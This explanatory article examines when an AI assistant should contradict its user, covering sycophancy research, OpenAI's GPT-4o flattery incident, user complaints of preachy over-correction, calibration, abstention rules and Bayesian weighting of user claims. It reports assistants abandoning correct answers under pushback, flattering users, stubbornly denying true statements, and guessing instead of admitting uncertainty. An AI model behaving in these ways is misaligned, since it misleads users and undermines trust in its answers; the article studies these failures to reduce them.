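# When an AI assistant should contradict its user, and how strongly

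## The choice an assistant faces when it disagrees with its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage, then trained further by its developer to give useful replies. Users ask an assistant to check their working, mention a supposed fact while asking a question, or object to its last answer, and sometimes the assistant's answer conflicts with what they think. The assistant can then contradict the user, which means telling them that something they said, did or plan is wrong, or it can keep quiet or give way. Which of these serves the user depends on who is right, and the assistant can seldom be certain of that.

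OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the launch announcement for a ChatGPT model, includes a small disagreement of this kind. A user has solved the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1, got x = 3, and asks whether the work looks okay. The answer is wrong, because x = 3 makes the left side √10, about 3.16, and the right side 2. The older model, GPT‑5.3 Instant, approved the answer, then noticed the mismatch and wrongly concluded that the equation has no real solution. GPT‑5.5 Instant also approved the answer at first, but after noticing the mismatch it rechecked the algebra, found that the user had written x² − x − 6 where the terms add up to x² − 3x − 6, and reached the correct solution, (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37.

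### Four cases

The user's answer and the assistant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four possibilities. In GPT‑5.5's reply, only the assistant is right. In GPT‑5.3's, both are wrong, which shows that an assistant can detect a user's error without finding the right answer. GPT‑5.3 was justified in rejecting x = 3, which fails, but a user who accepted its replacement answer would have been no better off.

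Sometimes the user is right and the assistant is wrong, so a user's objection can be evidence of a mistake. In September 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The correct answer is four, but the voice mode answered three, spelled the word out letter by letter, and kept answering three each time Husk objected (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). An OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode ran on an older model, which could have passed the question to a stronger one but hadn't. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger that handoff, and the employee conceded the point.

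In the last case, the user and the assistant are both right. This is impossible on a question with a single correct answer, but it happens when the assistant misreads the user and contradicts a stronger claim than the one the user made. In *GPT-5.3 Instant*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained of writing carefully limited claims ("some people may", "in certain cases") and being told that this does not apply to everyone. Both statements are true, but the user has to use another turn to clear up the misreading.

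### Why no fixed rule is good enough

Suppose an assistant and its user disagree on 100 hypothetical questions, each with one right answer, and the assistant is right on 60, the user on 30 and neither on 10. The same arithmetic works with real figures. An assistant that always yields would finish with 30 right answers, while one that never yields would finish with 60. Choosing the right side every time would raise the total to 90. No policy that only chooses between the two existing answers can get the other 10, which require a fresh attempt, a web search or a question back to the user.

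Moderation doesn't help. An assistant that yields at random in half of the disagreements gets 45 right on average (half of 30 plus half of 60), which is worse than plain stubbornness. What does help is some ability to tell the cases apart, even a crude one. Suppose the assistant can do no more than notice what a question is about, and the 100 disagreements split like this:

| Subject of the disagreement | Assistant right | User right | Neither right |
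|---|---|---|---|
| Long-settled facts (50) | 42 | 4 | 4 |
| Recent events (50) | 18 | 26 | 6 |
| All (100) | 60 | 30 | 10 |

An assistant that holds its position on settled facts and yields on recent events gets 42 + 26 = 68 answers right. That is eight more than it would get by always holding and 22 short of the ideal, which seems about what to expect from such a crude signal.

An assistant can also ask for clarification instead of holding its position or yielding. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, train models to choose explicitly among asking for clarification, going along with the user and countering the user. Their scoring rule rewards right answers and penalizes each clarifying question, as well as countering a user who has applied no misleading pressure. Without these penalties, an assistant would question and object constantly.

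### Where the habit of giving way comes from

Much of the research on this choice began with assistants that gave in to users too easily. Sycophancy is the usual name for seeking the user's approval at the expense of accuracy or candour. Factual sycophancy is a narrower term for giving a user's false claim more weight than the evidence for it warrants.

The standard explanation for why assistants tend to agree with their users is the way developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer hearing that they are right, the assistant will learn to tell them so.

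Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for that tendency in the preference data itself. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT‑4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which better matched the user's views. Then they fitted a model of the human choices:

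P(reply A preferred to reply B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A shows more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight αᵢ measures how much people care about that feature, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features.

The behaviour of assistants at the time fits this. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by responding to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT‑4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure of it, an assistant's accuracy could fall by up to 27%.

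But the same evidence suggests that preference training only partly explains sycophancy. People and preference models usually favoured truthful replies over well-written sycophantic ones, though not reliably. When the researchers optimised replies harder against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased.

The best-known failure in a deployed product began on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that users soon found absurdly agreeable. By Sunday the 27th the company was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The longer post-mortem, *Expanding on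 what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings and released the model. Such ratings tend to miss sycophancy, because it can make users like a model more.

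The trouble with GPT‑4o was as much about flattery and stoking emotions as about facts. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project whose researchers distinguish numerical sycophancy, which shifts the answer itself towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is the praise and reassurance around the answer. An assistant can show either kind without the other.

AI assistants still abandon correct answers when users object. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report from UNESCO and University College London, whose researchers objected to correct climate answers from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report does not break the results down by model. Assistants also validate users excessively when giving personal advice, and Anthropic has studied how the rate varies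 by topic.

### Complaints in the other direction

Since then, some users have complained of the opposite fault on OpenAI's own forum. Their reports are unverified and come from people annoyed enough to post. In *Permanently deleting this app. Genuinely cant’t talk about anything without being patronized*, a user reported that ChatGPT confidently denied their true statements about the news. They told it to run a search, which they said proved them right, but it moved on without acknowledging the error. Another user, in *I’m tired of having to turn every message into a prompt*, perceived a "corrective-first" style from GPT‑5.3 onward.

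Some of these complaints are unconvincing. In *ChatGPT Pedantacy Problems*, a user called a group of small Qwen language models notoriously unstable and cited one model that had parroted its input. ChatGPT cautioned against generalising from one odd result. The user found this pedantic, but the caution looks reasonable, even if the user hadn't asked for it.

In *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI acknowledged feedback that the previous model could seem "overly cautious or preachy", though this was more about refusals and moralising than about contradiction. A later update to GPT‑5.5 Instant aimed to make the model adapt when users push back instead of repeating itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want*. Whether that is an improvement depends on who was right before the user pushed back. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*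 covers users who find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever. Forum posts can't establish how common either fault is, but training against sycophancy carries a known risk of over-correction, in which the assistant resists so strongly that it also rejects true claims and good evidence.

### Confidence, calibration, odds, reliability and base rate

Choosing well between holding and yielding takes a few ideas from probability.

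Confidence here means the probability, from 0 to 1, that the assistant gives to its own answer being right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Checking it takes many answers, because a single one can't show whether a confidence of 0.8 was sensible. If the assistant gives 100 answers at 0.8 and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

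A well-calibrated assistant can still be bad at choosing when to yield. In the example of 100 disagreements, an assistant that reported 0.6 confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help it decide when to yield. An assistant that distinguished settled facts from recent events would report 0.84 on the former (42 of 50) and 0.36 on the latter (18 of 50). It would be just as well calibrated, and would get the eight extra right answers because its confidence differs between the two groups.

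Yielding makes sense in the 50 disagreements about recent events because the user is right in 26 of them (0.52) and the assistant in only 18 (0.36). The assistant's low accuracy would not be enough reason on its own. If the user had been right in only 10 and neither party in 22, the assistant's answer would still have been more likely to be right than the user's, and checking again would probably have been better than relying on either.

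Odds express a probability as a ratio, p/(1 − p), so 0.8 becomes 4 to 1 and 0.5 becomes 1 to 1. They can also compare two parties. If the assistant is right in 60 cases and the user in 30, the odds are 2 to 1 in the assistant's favour. Odds are convenient because updating them on new evidence takes only a multiplication. Suppose the user now supplies a detailed derivation, and users do that three times as often when they are right as when the assistant is. The odds fall from 2 to 1 to 2 to 3, so the user is now more likely than the assistant to be right.

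Reliability is how often a party is right on questions of a given kind, and it can differ widely between kinds. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT flatly denied that it had happened. That version's training data ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts that two days after the raid, journalism researchers at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. "Questions about this week's news" is therefore too broad a class to have a single reliability figure, and an assistant that has not searched should use the lower figure for answers given without a search.

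A base rate is how common something is in a group before anyone looks at the particular case, and it is easy to choose the wrong group. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions. It agrees with the user on 900 and is right on 860 of them. It disagrees on the other 100 and is right on 60. Its base rate of being right is 92% across all questions but 60% when it disagrees with the user. An assistant that reasoned "I am right 92% of the time, so the user is probably mistaken" would be far too sure of itself, because its errors are more common in disagreements.

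### The order of the decisions

The choice breaks into smaller ones, each of which depends on those before it. In the algebra problem, the assistant first judges how sure it is that it is right. It can be nearly certain, because substituting x = 3 into the equation gives √10 = 2. It then decides how much weight to give the user's view. That view counts for very little here because the user's written steps contain a visible slip, though it would count for more if the user had reported something the assistant couldn't check. Next, the assistant considers who should have the last word. The solution is a matter of arithmetic, but the user decides what to hand in. The assistant should speak up, because the user asked whether the work looked okay and the slip changes the answer. It should point out the faulty line without hedging, because a hedge would misstate how strong the evidence is. If the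 user objects, the assistant should redo the substitution and consider any reason the user gives, then keep or change its answer according to what it finds.

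## Estimating how likely the assistant is to be right

In the algebra problem, the assistant could substitute x = 3 and see that it fails. Few questions can be checked so easily, so an assistant usually has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. One way to use this estimate is selective prediction, an idea older than language models, in which a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. For an assistant, abstaining can mean saying "I don't know", or leaving a claim unchallenged when it can't confidently reject it.

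### Chow's rule

A selective system produces its best answer, attaches a confidence p to it and compares p with the threshold. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs d, somewhere between 0 and 1. Answering then has an expected cost of

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

while abstaining costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ d, which rearranges to

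p ≥ 1 − d

Under Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, a system answers only when p, its probability of being right, is above a threshold. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to show that the estimate of p only has to be accurate near the threshold. Once the system knows that p is above 0.8, it will answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

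The confidence the assistant needs depends on how many times more harmful a wrong answer is than no answer. If a wrong drug dose does 20 times as much harm as "I don't know", d is 0.05 and the assistant needs a confidence of 0.95. If a wrong release date for a film is only twice as bad as no date, 0.5 is enough. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this difference with a version of the rule that gives each question its own abstention cost.

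### The risk-coverage curve

A developer who doesn't know the costs exactly can look at how the system performs at every threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls. Here are ten hypothetical answers ranked by confidence, with the coverage and risk of a system that answers everything down to that row:

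| Rank | Confidence | Result | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.94 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.86 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.82 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.75 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.66 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.58 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.47 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.34 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

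If the penalty for abstaining is 0.3, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.7 and the system answers the first six questions. One error and four abstentions give a total penalty of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Answering all ten or abstaining on all ten would give 3. Answering the seventh question as well would have lowered the total to 1.9, but nobody could have known beforehand that the answer at 0.66 was right. The confident error in fourth place does the most damage, because it limits a developer who wants a risk below 10% to 30% coverage.

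The average of the risk column, 0.153, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), a common summary in which lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that, for any fixed coverage, the lowest risk comes from accepting the questions with the smallest chance of error. The curve therefore depends on how the confidence scores rank the answers, and it would stay the same if every score were far too high but the ranking didn't change.

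### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. Psychologists call a similar property metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random ranking. The ten answers above form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer ranks higher in 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76.

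An assistant can be well calibrated but unable to discriminate between its right and wrong answers, or the reverse. Suppose two assistants each get seven of ten questions right. The first always reports 0.7 and, like the earlier assistant that reported 0.6 in every disagreement, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. The second reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 0.978, almost 28 points too high. Under Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.3, both assistants answer every question and make three errors each. A developer who noticed the second assistant's pattern could eliminate its errors by raising its threshold to 0.97, but no threshold would help the first.

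Researchers often measure miscalibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that reducing ECE barely changed discrimination in one case. On 554 placement decisions, OpenAI's GPT‑4.1 had an average confidence of 0.973, based on its token probabilities, but was right only 53% of the time. Temperature scaling, which flattens a model's probabilities by a constant factor fitted to past results, cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. AUROC, a measure of discrimination, went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

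A simple correction based on past answers can therefore often fix poor calibration, while improving discrimination requires better information about each answer. An assistant still needs calibrated probabilities to apply Chow's threshold or to compare its chances of being right with the user's.

A model can usefully distinguish the problems it is likely to solve from those it isn't, even at the edge of its abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its probability of success on each. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its advance estimates ranked its successes above its failures with an AUROC of 0.714.

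### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of producing that exact text. This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which not every provider offers. The result also depends on wording as well as knowledge. Long answers get low probabilities, and a model may spread its probability over several ways of phrasing the same fact, so that each phrasing gets a low probability even when their total is high.

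The usual way to correct for length is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small reasoning model, on science questions and found that averaging the log-probabilities instead of summing them lowered the ECE from 0.576 to 0.383. A variant often called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence estimate. It takes one more short call, and lowered the ECE in that test to between 0.32 and 0.34, depending on the prompt.

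Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples match, the confidence is 0.7. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and a mistake the model makes every time gets a confidence of 1.0. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared methods on 50 graduate-level science questions with GPT‑4.1-mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence had a better AURC than agreement, 0.30 against 0.44. With so few questions, these differences could easily be noise, and none of the signals was reliable enough to use alone for deciding when to abstain.

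The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This takes a few extra tokens, and on some recent models it works better than repeated sampling. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.851 and an ECE of 0.025, while agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.749 and an ECE of 0.090. Stated confidence also ranked answers better than agreement did for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, but not for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. On two other sets of results in the same paper, stated confidence had an AUROC of only about 0.62 to 0.75 across the four models.

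Some models state their confidence much more accurately than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT‑5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its answers fell in the 90–100% band, so its stated confidence is little help in ranking them. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question but still had the best calibration score. Newer models weren't always better calibrated, so a developer who switches models should recheck the old threshold.

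Stated confidence values also tend to cluster on a few numbers, so a threshold can separate answers only coarsely. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) addresses this by combining stated confidence with token probabilities. When the model writes "95", for example, the method computes the expected value from the probabilities of all the digits the model could have written in each place. For Qwen3-32B, this raised AUROC by 0.9 points over stated confidence alone and by 4.7 over token probabilities alone.

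A probe reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that the model computes as it works. The developer collects hidden states from questions with known answers and trains a small classifier to predict which answers are right. In its simplest form the classifier is

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are fitted weights, and σ is the logistic function. Running a probe is cheap, but training it takes labelled data and access to the model's internals.

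*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found probes far better calibrated than stated confidence on four sets of factual questions, using two families of open models. The researchers then trained the models to state the probe's scores as their own confidence. Neither the probe nor the retrained models could detect wrong answers that a model gives consistently. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes don't consistently carry over from one domain to another.

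A probe's apparent skill may come partly from recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in the reasoning, hidden states added little predictive value across questions once the baseline included difficulty, though they could still help distinguish between two answers to the same question. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the probe missed errors caused by gaps in a model's abilities more often than it missed near misses. An assistant that checks such a probe before contradicting a user is therefore more likely to get false reassurance when the model lacks the ability to answer correctly.

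Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured four signals on the same 195 trivia questions, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows how well each signal ranked the model's answers after a user had told it that it was wrong and supplied a false answer:

| Signal | ECE, first answer | AUROC, first answer | AUROC after the user's false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
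| Average token probability | 0.230 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.118 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Stated confidence ranked the first answers barely better than chance, while the other three measures did better and were about equal to one another. Two of those three became unreliable after the user's message. On this model, as Tran found, the probe's score tends to rise when the model keeps a wrong answer, so after an objection it partly measures persistence. An assistant that re-estimates its confidence after an objection may therefore get a worse estimate than its first. P(True) still ranked answers well, but these results come from one small, older model, and the order of the measures could easily differ on a current one.

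For a developer with only ordinary access to a current model, the model's stated confidence seems a sensible place to start, provided the developer corrects it using a few hundred answers to the kinds of questions the assistant will face. Many of those answers should come from disagreements with users, where an assistant can be much less reliable.

### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

A good confidence estimate does little for users if training has taught the model to answer even when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary benchmarks encourage this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting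 uncertainty. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, which over time favours models that guess.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and put the penalty in the question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner picks. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

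p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty of 3 as 2.) Apart from the scale, this is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − t for abstaining.

The usual scoring counts a wrong answer the same as no answer. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT‑5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher. But if each error subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −56.2 points per 100 questions and GPT‑5-mini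 scores −4.8.

The same conflict can discourage developers from adopting a safeguard that works. Kalai and colleagues tried a version of the agreement check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers are consistent and abstains if they aren't. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while the share of questions answered wrongly fell from about 28% to 9%. Coverage, the share of questions answered, dropped from about 99% to 70%, and risk, the share of those answers that were wrong, dropped from 28% to 13%. Anyone ranking models by accuracy would have rejected the change. When the instructions explained the scoring, the check improved the scores of all four models tested, at every penalty for wrong answers.

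Telling a model about the penalty also helps by itself. At a penalty of 1, GPT‑5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt explained the scoring. But at penalties of 3 and 9, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT‑5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

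This argument is a reason to train models with rewards based on a range of stated thresholds instead of a single hidden one. With a hidden threshold, a model has to settle on one level of caution, which will be wrong for some uses. If the prompt states the threshold, the same model can learn to answer more readily at 0.5 than at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call the target behavioural calibration, meaning that the model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. A tester can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

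Rewarding low calibration error would not achieve the same thing, because a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would have zero calibration error. But users almost never state a threshold in ordinary conversation, so the assistant has to infer from context how bad a mistake would be, and training on stated penalties doesn't directly teach that.

### Sending uncertain questions to a person

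*Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) studies a system that abstains on uncertain questions and passes them to a human expert. The system estimates uncertainty from the length of a reasoning model's working, the text the model generates before its final answer, because models tend to write more on questions they get wrong. Long working is a sign that a question is difficult, but making a model reason for longer on a given question tends to improve its accuracy. To hand over 10% of questions, the system sets a length limit that the working exceeds on 10% of them.

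On 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, the method cut Qwen3 235B's error rate from about 3% to under 1% by handing over 7.5% of questions. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from about 6% to 3% when 20% were handed over, though most of that gain came by 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve. The authors suspect that OpenAI's optimisation of the model's reasoning weakened the link between length and difficulty. If so, that link could disappear from one model version to the next.

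The "fail fast" part of the system puts a quicker model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. It uses P(True) to choose between answering, passing the question to the reasoning model and sending it straight to the expert. When Llama handled 60% of questions without the reasoning model, waiting times fell by nearly 40% and DeepSeek R1's costs fell by 46%. Accuracy with R1 also fell, from 96% to 91%, averaged over hand-over rates from 0 to 20%.

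These error rates cover only the questions that the machines answer. For the rest, Zellinger and Thomson assume an expert who replies instantly and is never wrong. On 1,000 questions, Qwen3 alone would make about 28 errors. If the system hands 75 questions to the expert and the error rate on the other 925 is 1%, roughly 9 of those errors are among the 925 and 19 are among the 75. Qwen3 would then have been right on 56 of the questions it handed over, or about three quarters. An expert who got fewer than that right would make the combined result worse than Qwen3's alone. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that people may struggle with the same hard questions as the model, and recommend choosing experts by their performance on those questions. A system could also compare the model's likely error with the person's before handing over a question.

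### What confidence leaves out

The same gap exists when an assistant considers contradicting its user, because even a well-calibrated confidence doesn't measure how reliable the user is on the question. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes/no questions with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70 right. Suppose also that the user is right on 90% of such questions, and that their mistakes are independent of the assistant's. The two disagree when exactly one of them is right. The assistant is the one who is right on 70 × 0.1 = 7 questions, and the user on 30 × 0.9 = 27, so the assistant is right in only 21% of the disagreements. If the user is right 60% of the time, the numbers are 28 and 18, and the assistant is right in 61% of the disagreements. At the same confidence of 0.7, the assistant should therefore defer to the first user but not to the second.

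## Working out how much weight the user's view deserves

The difference between those two users follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The user's statement is the evidence here, and the weight it deserves depends on how much more often users make such a statement when it is true than when it is false.

### Bayes' rule with two opinions

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The assistant gives A a probability p of 0.85, and then the user says B. If such users are right with probability r, they say B with probability r when B is correct and 1 − r when A is. In odds form:

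odds of A after the user speaks = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

The starting odds are 0.85/0.15, or 5.67 to 1. If r is 0.7, they fall to 5.67 × 0.3/0.7 = 2.43 to 1, a probability of 71%. The assistant should still contradict the user, but less firmly. If r is 0.9, the odds fall to 0.63 to 1, or 39%. B is now the likelier answer, so the assistant should defer to the user without treating B as settled.

| User's reliability | Assistant's confidence in A after the user says B |
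|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 59% |
| 0.85 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 23% |

When a question has two possible answers and the user disagrees with the assistant, the assistant should yield if the user's reliability, meaning how often they are right, is higher than its own confidence. Disagreement from a user who is right half the time provides no information, and disagreement from one who is usually wrong should make the assistant more confident in its own answer. When the user's reliability and the assistant's confidence are close, a small error in estimating reliability is enough to change the decision, and a developer will seldom know it to within ten percentage points.

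When there are more than two possible answers, the weight the user's view deserves depends on which mistakes people make. Suppose there are four options. The assistant gives A a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, and the user, who is right 70% of the time, says B. If mistaken users spread evenly over the wrong options, the probability of A falls to 65%. But B may be a popular misconception, so that when A is correct, all of the 30% of users who are mistaken choose B. The probability of A then stays at 85%. A fairly reliable user's answer can therefore be almost worthless as evidence when it is a common misconception.

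### Where the simple sum fails

The formula assumes that the user and the assistant make their mistakes independently. They often don't, because both may have learned the same error from the same websites. Here are 1,000 hypothetical yes/no questions, with the assistant right on 850 and the user on 700 in both columns:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 655 |
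| Only the assistant right | 255 | 195 |
| Only the user right | 105 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 105 |
| Assistant right when they disagree | 71% | 81% |
| Both right when they agree | 93% | 86% |

Agreement between the user and the assistant is less reassuring when they tend to make the same mistakes. Shared errors also make the more reliable party, here the assistant, more likely to be right when the two disagree, because a larger share of its mistakes are ones the user makes too. A developer with a log of past disagreements can count how often each side was right instead of making an assumption about shared errors.

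A second complication is that the user has often read the assistant's answer before giving a view, so agreement may show only that the user trusted the assistant. How much an objection should count depends on how often users object to right answers and how often to wrong ones. If they object to 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by four. Odds of 5.67 fall to 1.42, which lowers confidence from 85% to 59%. If the user doesn't object, confidence rises slightly, from 85% to 89%. The same user repeating the same objection adds little, so the assistant shouldn't divide the odds by four again each time.

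The user may also know something that the assistant doesn't. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines someone who trusts a weather forecaster but has secretly seeded the clouds. The forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. The person should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if told about the seeding. Similarly, when a user reports a new symptom, the assistant should work out what it would have concluded with that symptom included, instead of weighing its old answer against the user's.

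An assistant should therefore separate what users observe from what they infer. Suppose it is 85% sure that a piece of code will run. If a user who is right 70% of the time merely thinks the code won't run, the assistant's confidence should drop to 71%. But suppose the user has run the code and reports an error. If users report errors for 95% of code that fails and 3% of code that works (perhaps because they ran an older version), confidence should drop to 15%. Similarly, a user who reports pain on breathing in and blames their heart is a good source on the pain but a much weaker one on the cause. Users are nearly always the best source on what they want from the conversation.

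### The debate over peer disagreement

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of the problem, in which two people have the same evidence and regard each other as equally good at judging it, yet reach opposite conclusions. The equal weight view, which Elga defends, holds that each should think the other just as likely to be right.

In Elga's example, you and a friend you consider an equally good judge watch the finish of a horse race. You think Horse A won, and your friend thinks Horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right just because the judgement was yours, then over a long series of such disagreements you would become almost certain that you had the better record, without ever learning who won a race. Elga finds that absurd, and it would be just as absurd for an assistant to reason this way. A developer who estimates users' reliability by letting the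 assistant decide who was right will get a log biased in the assistant's favour.

Elga's full statement of the view also covers people who aren't equally likely to be right. On this view, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of this kind under these circumstances. For example, if you expected to be right in 80% of disagreements in hot weather, because your friend can't think straight in the heat, then on a hot day you should be 80% confident that you're right.

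Considering the circumstances of a disagreement also resolves an apparent counterexample. Two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first shouldn't drop to 50% confidence in $28, because someone who finds a friend's answer absurd is usually right. If the friend finds $28 equally absurd, and neither side has usually been right in such disputes, 50% is reasonable again.

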